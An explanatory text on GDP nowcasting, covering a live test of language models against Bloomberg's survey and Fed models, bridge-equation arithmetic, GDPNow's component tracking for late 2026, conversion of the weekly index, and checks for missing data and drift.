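The remaining option is to collect nowcasts before the figures exist. Zhao and colleagues did this for 16 US indicators, including GDP, consumer prices, payrolls, retail sales and housing starts. They asked four models from 2025, all with web search, for a new nowcast every hour until each official release, covering releases from December 2025 to early May 2026. The benchmarks were Bloomberg's survey, an automatically chosen time-series model (ARIMA) and five nowcasts from regional Federal Reserve banks, three of them for GDP.

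Their main score weights each indicator by how strongly share prices have reacted to surprises in it. A surprise is the gap between the official figure and Bloomberg's median, and a typical upward surprise in consumer prices lowers share prices by about 0.11%. The researchers turned each nowcast into a predicted share-price move and compared that with the actual move around the release:

score = (*S* − *M*)/(*S* + *M*),

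where *M* is the model's sum of squared errors and *S* is the sum for Bloomberg's survey. A score of 0 matches the survey and 1 is perfect.

| Nowcaster | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.004 |
| Bloomberg survey | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.028 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.029 |
| ARIMA | −0.118 |
| Qwen3-80B | −0.122 |

GPT-5 tied with the survey, because its lead was well within the margin of error. GPT-5's score was −0.017 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell to −0.132 when measured by the median nowcast on the day before each release. The average of the four models beat the survey on only 4 of the 16 indicators. Consumer prices, retail sales and the price index for consumer spending accounted for 87% of the shortfall.

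Consumer prices, the manufacturing purchasing managers' index, retail sales and GDP make up 79% of the score's weight. The alternatives also have problems. With one that sums squared errors relative to each indicator's size, removing each model's worst miss moved Qwen3-235B from fourth to second.

The GDP results are limited because the test covers only two quarters. For the fourth quarter of 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5's final nowcast was 4.24% at an annual rate, compared with a survey median of 2.8% and BEA's first estimate of 1.4%. For the first quarter of 2026, the researchers simulated a one-dollar bet every hour on a prediction market. Bets based on the New York Fed's nowcast earned the most, and those based on the St. Louis Fed's nowcast lost money. Three of the language models did better than the Atlanta Fed's GDPNow.

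GPT-5 alone placed 1,423 of these bets in the March window, but they all depended on the same growth figure, so they amount to one observation. BEA reported 2.0%, the bottom of the winning range of 2.0–2.5%. If it had reported 1.9%, the New York Fed's most profitable run of bets would have been a total loss.

A follow-up from July to August 2026 compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 working alone with a team of copies, in which one did the research and another checked it. The team scored 0.020 and the single model −0.080. The team did better because its nowcasts stayed closer to the survey and, when they departed from it, did so in the right direction more often (54% of cases, against 38% for the single model). The difference was not significant on this score, and the comparison lasted only about a month. An ordinary equation can be tested on 40 past quarters at once, but a live test would take ten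 years to collect that many because GDP adds only four observations a year.

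## Reading a live nowcast as data arrive

Once a tested model is in use, much of the forecaster's work is explaining why the nowcast has moved. In a bridge equation, the move is the surprise in the new figure multiplied by its weight, which was 0.25 for month 2 of the invented quarter. If that month comes out at 0.7% instead of the expected 0.4%, then

surprise = 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3

change in the nowcast = 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075 points.

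The nowcast rises from 0.56% to 0.635%, or from 2.3% to 2.6% at an annual rate.

Most releases also revise earlier months. If the same release lowers month 1 from 0.6% to 0.5%, the nowcast falls by 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 points. Month 1's weight is now 0.3 instead of 0.425 because the model no longer uses it to forecast month 2. A cut of 0.3 points to month 1 would more than cancel the gain from month 2, so a release that beats expectations can still lower the nowcast.

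### How GDPNow works

GDPNow forecasts 13 components of GDP, such as consumer spending on services and investment in equipment, and adds them up much as BEA does. Bridge equations link the monthly source data to the components. The Atlanta Fed fills in missing months of data partly with a dynamic factor.

Monthly data track some components of GDP poorly, such as investment in intellectual property. GDPNow therefore averages two forecasts of each component, one from a bridge equation that uses monthly data and one from past quarterly figures alone, according to *The Atlanta Feds GDPNow model during the pandemic* (2021), TABE's slides for a business economists' webinar. The weights depend on past accuracy, and the bridge equation's weight generally rises as monthly data arrive.

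The Atlanta Fed does not adjust its nowcast by judgement. It also does not change the code until BEA has published its advance estimate for the quarter, so changes in the nowcast come only from the data.

A component's effect on GDP growth depends on its share of GDP. In the current figures, one extra point of growth in consumer spending adds about 0.67 points to GDP growth, while one extra point in equipment investment adds only about 0.06.

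### The fourth quarter of 2026

The table follows GDPNow's nowcast for the fourth quarter, using the contributions published by the Atlanta Fed (2026). All figures are in percentage points of annualised growth, and the contributions in each row add up to the nowcast, apart from rounding.

| Date | Main releases | Nowcast | Consumer spending | Equipment | Housing | Net exports | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
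| 29 Oct | first nowcast | 3.2 | 1.79 | 0.70 | −0.18 | −0.41 | 1.32 |
| 2 Nov | manufacturing survey, construction | 3.7 | 1.94 | 0.77 | 0.05 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 18 Nov | housing starts | 3.2 | 1.72 | 0.73 | −0.29 | −0.46 | 1.50 |
| 25 Nov | 3rd-quarter GDP, October spending | 2.9 | 1.44 | 0.81 | −0.37 | −0.54 | 1.57 |
| 27 Nov | early trade and inventory data | 1.9 | 1.43 | 1.35 | −0.37 | −1.95 | 1.43 |
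| 1 Dec | manufacturing survey, construction | 3.1 | 2.21 | 1.69 | −0.11 | −2.15 | 1.47 |
| 3 Dec | services survey, car sales | 2.7 | 1.98 | 1.50 | −0.12 | −2.15 | 1.45 |
| 4 Dec | jobs report | 1.8 | 1.38 | 1.30 | −0.27 | −1.95 | 1.34 |
| 8 Dec | full trade report | 1.6 | 1.68 | 1.19 | −0.27 | −2.33 | 1.34 |

The rise on 2 November came mostly from housing and consumer spending, but weaker data had reversed both gains by 18 November. The fall on 25 November came almost entirely from consumer spending.

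On 27 November, the forecast for import growth rose from 8.2% to 19.3%, and the contribution of net exports to GDP growth fell by 1.41 percentage points. GDP measures domestic production, and statisticians subtract imports only because the same goods already appear in spending, investment or inventories. If a company imports servers, equipment investment rises and net exports fall by the same amount, so the purchase itself does not change GDP.

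GDPNow's equipment contribution rose by only 0.54 points that day, and inventories fell slightly. Some of the imports may have replaced American goods, which would mean weaker production. Or the monthly data may not yet show where the goods went, in which case the nowcast is too low. The third-quarter revision makes the second explanation plausible. Trade subtracted about as much in BEA's second estimate as in the first, but BEA found more investment and consumer spending and raised its growth estimate by 0.9 points.

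Gold is a less likely explanation. Gold bars can inflate the import figures without being part of GDP, but the October goods deficit reached a record $151.9 billion even with gold bars excluded, according to figures quoted in Econbrowser's *GDPNow Q4 at 1.6% down from 3.1%, SAAR* (2026).

The jump on 1 December is harder to justify. Consumer spending accounted for 0.78 points of it, although neither of the day's main releases measured consumer spending. The manufacturing survey probably raised the dynamic factor and therefore the forecasts for all unpublished months. Three days later, after the jobs report, every column in the table was back within about 0.1 points of its value on 27 November.

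The headline number on the Atlanta Fed's website skipped several of these steps because the bank updates it only on scheduled dates. EconoTimes' *Atlanta Fed GDPNow Rises to 3.1% for Q4 2026 U.S. Growth* (2026) reported a rise from 2.9% but not the 1.9% in between. The headline then fell from 3.1% to 1.6% on the day of the trade report. That timing exaggerates the role of trade, because 1.3 points of the 1.5-point fall came before the report. Over the whole week, consumer spending and equipment each subtracted about 0.5 points, and net exports only 0.2.

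### GDPNow's record

From the third quarter of 2011 to the second quarter of 2025, GDPNow's final nowcast missed BEA's first estimate by 0.77 percentage points on average, with an RMSE of 1.17. If the errors followed a bell curve, the RMSE would be about 1.25 times the average miss. The actual ratio is 1.5, so a few very large misses account for much of the RMSE. The Atlanta Fed concludes that this record is not compelling evidence that GDPNow is more accurate than professional forecasters.

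These figures are for nowcasts made just before the release. On 8 December, the release was still seven weeks away, and errors are usually larger that early. A range of 1.2 points either side of 1.6% is therefore too narrow, even though it already runs from 0.4% to 2.8%.

GDPNow's final figure for the third quarter of 2026 was 3.3%. That was 0.1 percentage points below BEA's first estimate of 3.4%, which GDPNow is designed to forecast, and 1.0 points below the revised 4.3%. Economists had expected about 3.2%, according to *U.S. economy races ahead with 3.4% growth in third quarter* (Brown, 2026).

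GDPNow's forecast of total GDP growth was nearly exact because errors in its components mostly cancelled out. Its last forecast for consumer spending growth was 3.3%, according to Econbrowser's *On the Eve of the 2026Q3 Advance GDP Release* (2026), and BEA first reported 3.8%. That error made the GDP growth forecast about 0.3 points too low, so the other components together must have made it about 0.2 points too high. A forecaster who checks only the total would miss these errors, which show which equations to examine.

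### Converting the weekly index

The Dallas Fed put the 13-week average of its Weekly Economic Index at 3.13% in late November. The index is on the four-quarter scale, so it needs converting before it can be set beside GDPNow's quarterly rate. Annualised growth in the latest four published quarters was 0.2%, 2.5%, 2.2% and 4.3%, using the earliest figure from Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. Chaining them gives

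(1.002 × 1.025 × 1.022 × 1.043)^(1/4) = 1.0229,

which matches the official four-quarter growth of 2.29%. For the fourth quarter of 2026, the 0.2% drops out and the unknown rate *g* takes its place:

(1.025 × 1.022 × 1.043 × (1 + *g*))^(1/4) = 1.0313.

Solving this gives *g* = 3.5%, about twice GDPNow's figure of 8 December.

Small changes in the inputs change the estimate a lot. The index for the latest week, 3.36%, implies fourth-quarter growth of 4.5%. The 13-week average implies 4.4% if BEA's first estimate for the third quarter is used instead of the revised one. Five of the 13 weeks fall in the third quarter, so the average does not yet measure the fourth quarter alone.

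The index was too high earlier in the year. In late August its 13-week average was 2.79%, according to the Dallas Fed, but four-quarter growth through the third quarter was 2.29%. Converting the August average in the same way, with the quarterly rates now published, would have implied 6.4% growth for the third quarter. If the November average is also 0.5 points too high, the implied rate for the fourth quarter falls from 3.5% to 1.5%. The index therefore can't show which GDPNow estimate, 3.1% or 1.6%, is closer to actual growth.

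The two measures can also disagree because none of the index's ten series covers foreign trade, which subtracts 2.33 percentage points from GDPNow's latest estimate. MNI's *Dallas Fed WEI Surges In Latest Week* (2026) noted that the index had tracked domestic demand better than total GDP at the end of 2025.

### When releases are missing

Because of the 2025 shutdown, BEA cancelled its first two scheduled estimates for the third quarter and published its first official figure on 23 December. Before that release, GDPNow's estimate fell from 4.2% in late November to 3.5% on 5 December, according to MNI's *US macro weekly* (2025). By February, BEA's figure was 4.4%, closer to the November nowcast than to the December one.

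GDPNow's first nowcast for the fourth quarter of 2025 came on 23 December, about eight weeks later than in 2026. It started at 3.0%. On 8 January, reports on trade and wholesale trade raised it from 2.9% to 5.4%, according to an Atlanta Fed release table. It had fallen to 3.7% by 10 February (*Atlanta Fed GDPNow Estimate For Q4 GDP Growth Now Down To 3.7%* (2026)) and ended at 3.0% on 19 February (*Atlanta Fed GDPNow revises Q4 GDP growth down* (2026)). BEA reported 1.4% the next day and has since cut the figure to 0.2%.

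Economists also missed, but by less, with a consensus forecast of 2.5%. Capital Spectator's *US Growth Slows in Q4, but Early Q1 Data Signals a Rebound* (2026) reports that lower government spending, which it links to the shutdown, took 0.9 points off growth. Even if GDPNow captured none of that drop, 0.7 points of its 1.6-point miss had some other cause.

When a government shutdown interrupts data releases, a forecaster first has to find out whether a missing figure is late or will never be produced. If it is late, the model's own forecast can stand in until it arrives. The nowcast should then carry the wider error range of an earlier week, when it would normally contain the same amount of information. Purchasing managers' surveys and most of the Dallas Fed's weekly series come from private organisations, so they are less likely to be disrupted.

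Some figures are never published. The government did not survey consumer prices in October 2025, which left a permanent gap in a series that forecasters use to remove inflation from spending. The change over two months is still available, so the forecaster can split it evenly between them. Suppose the invented monthly indicator has no figure for month 1 but rises by 0.6% in total over months 1 and 2. The even split gives 0.3% for each month. If all the growth came in month 1, the bridge nowcast is only 0.015 points too low.

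Known events need a separate line in the forecast. Monthly indicators may not reflect the work that furloughed federal employees didn't do, but a forecaster can estimate it from the number furloughed. Subtracting 0.9 percentage points from GDPNow's final 3.0% would have given 2.1%, still too high but much closer to the reported 1.4%. The 0.9 figure only became available afterward, so a live estimate would have been rougher. Keeping the adjustment outside the model makes it easy to remove the next quarter, when the employees are back at work.

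The weekly index is a poor substitute for a missing quarter's growth rate. On 12 February 2026, its 13-week average was 2.31%. MNI combined that average with GDPNow's 3.7% for the unpublished fourth quarter and estimated first-quarter growth at roughly 1%. Chaining the quarters as above, with 3.8% and 4.4% for the second and third quarters, gives −2.5% instead. Replacing the nowcast with BEA's 1.4% for the fourth quarter gives −0.3%. BEA's first estimate of first-quarter growth was 2.0%.

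### Signs of trouble

When one volatile series causes a nowcast to swing, the nowcast needs to be checked against a measure that excludes that series. For trade, this measure is growth in final sales to private domestic purchasers, which covers consumer spending and fixed investment. On 27 November, GDPNow's forecast of this growth rose from 3.0% to 3.6% while its headline GDP forecast fell by a full percentage point, so private demand had not weakened. By 8 December, the private final sales forecast was 3.8%, down from 5.3% a week earlier. Econbrowser reports 3.25% and 4.53% for these two dates, but those are contributions to GDP growth, not growth rates.

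Drift in one direction is a separate problem, because a good nowcast already includes everything known and its next move should be as likely to be up as down. GDPNow fell for a long stretch in early 2026 and the official figure came in lower still, which suggests that the model was reacting too slowly to bad news. In the current quarter, six of the seven moves from 18 November to 8 December were downward. If each move were a coin toss, a split at least that uneven would happen one time in eight, so this is only weak evidence of drift. A more reliable check is to regress each change in the nowcast on the previous one, using many past quarters. A clearly positive slope means that the model reacts too slowly, and a clearly negative slope means that it overreacts, as GDPNow seems to have done on 1 December.

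Different models' estimates can also diverge. The New York Fed's model estimates growth from the common movement of many series, while GDPNow adds up estimates of GDP's components, as Econbrowser's *Deceleration in Nowcasted Final Sales to Private Domestic Purchasers, GDP [Updated]* (2025) points out. An import surge can therefore change GDPNow's estimate a lot and the New York Fed's very little. On 20 February 2026, GDPNow's estimate of first-quarter growth was 3.1% and the New York Fed's was about 2.4%. That gap was smaller than GDPNow's typical error, so it was no cause for concern. BEA's first figure was below both estimates.

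When the gap between two models' nowcasts keeps widening after one release, it usually comes from a single component. If the cause is a data problem, such as gold in the import figures, the forecaster can correct it. If both models handle the data properly, the forecaster has no good reason to pick one and can publish the average and the range.
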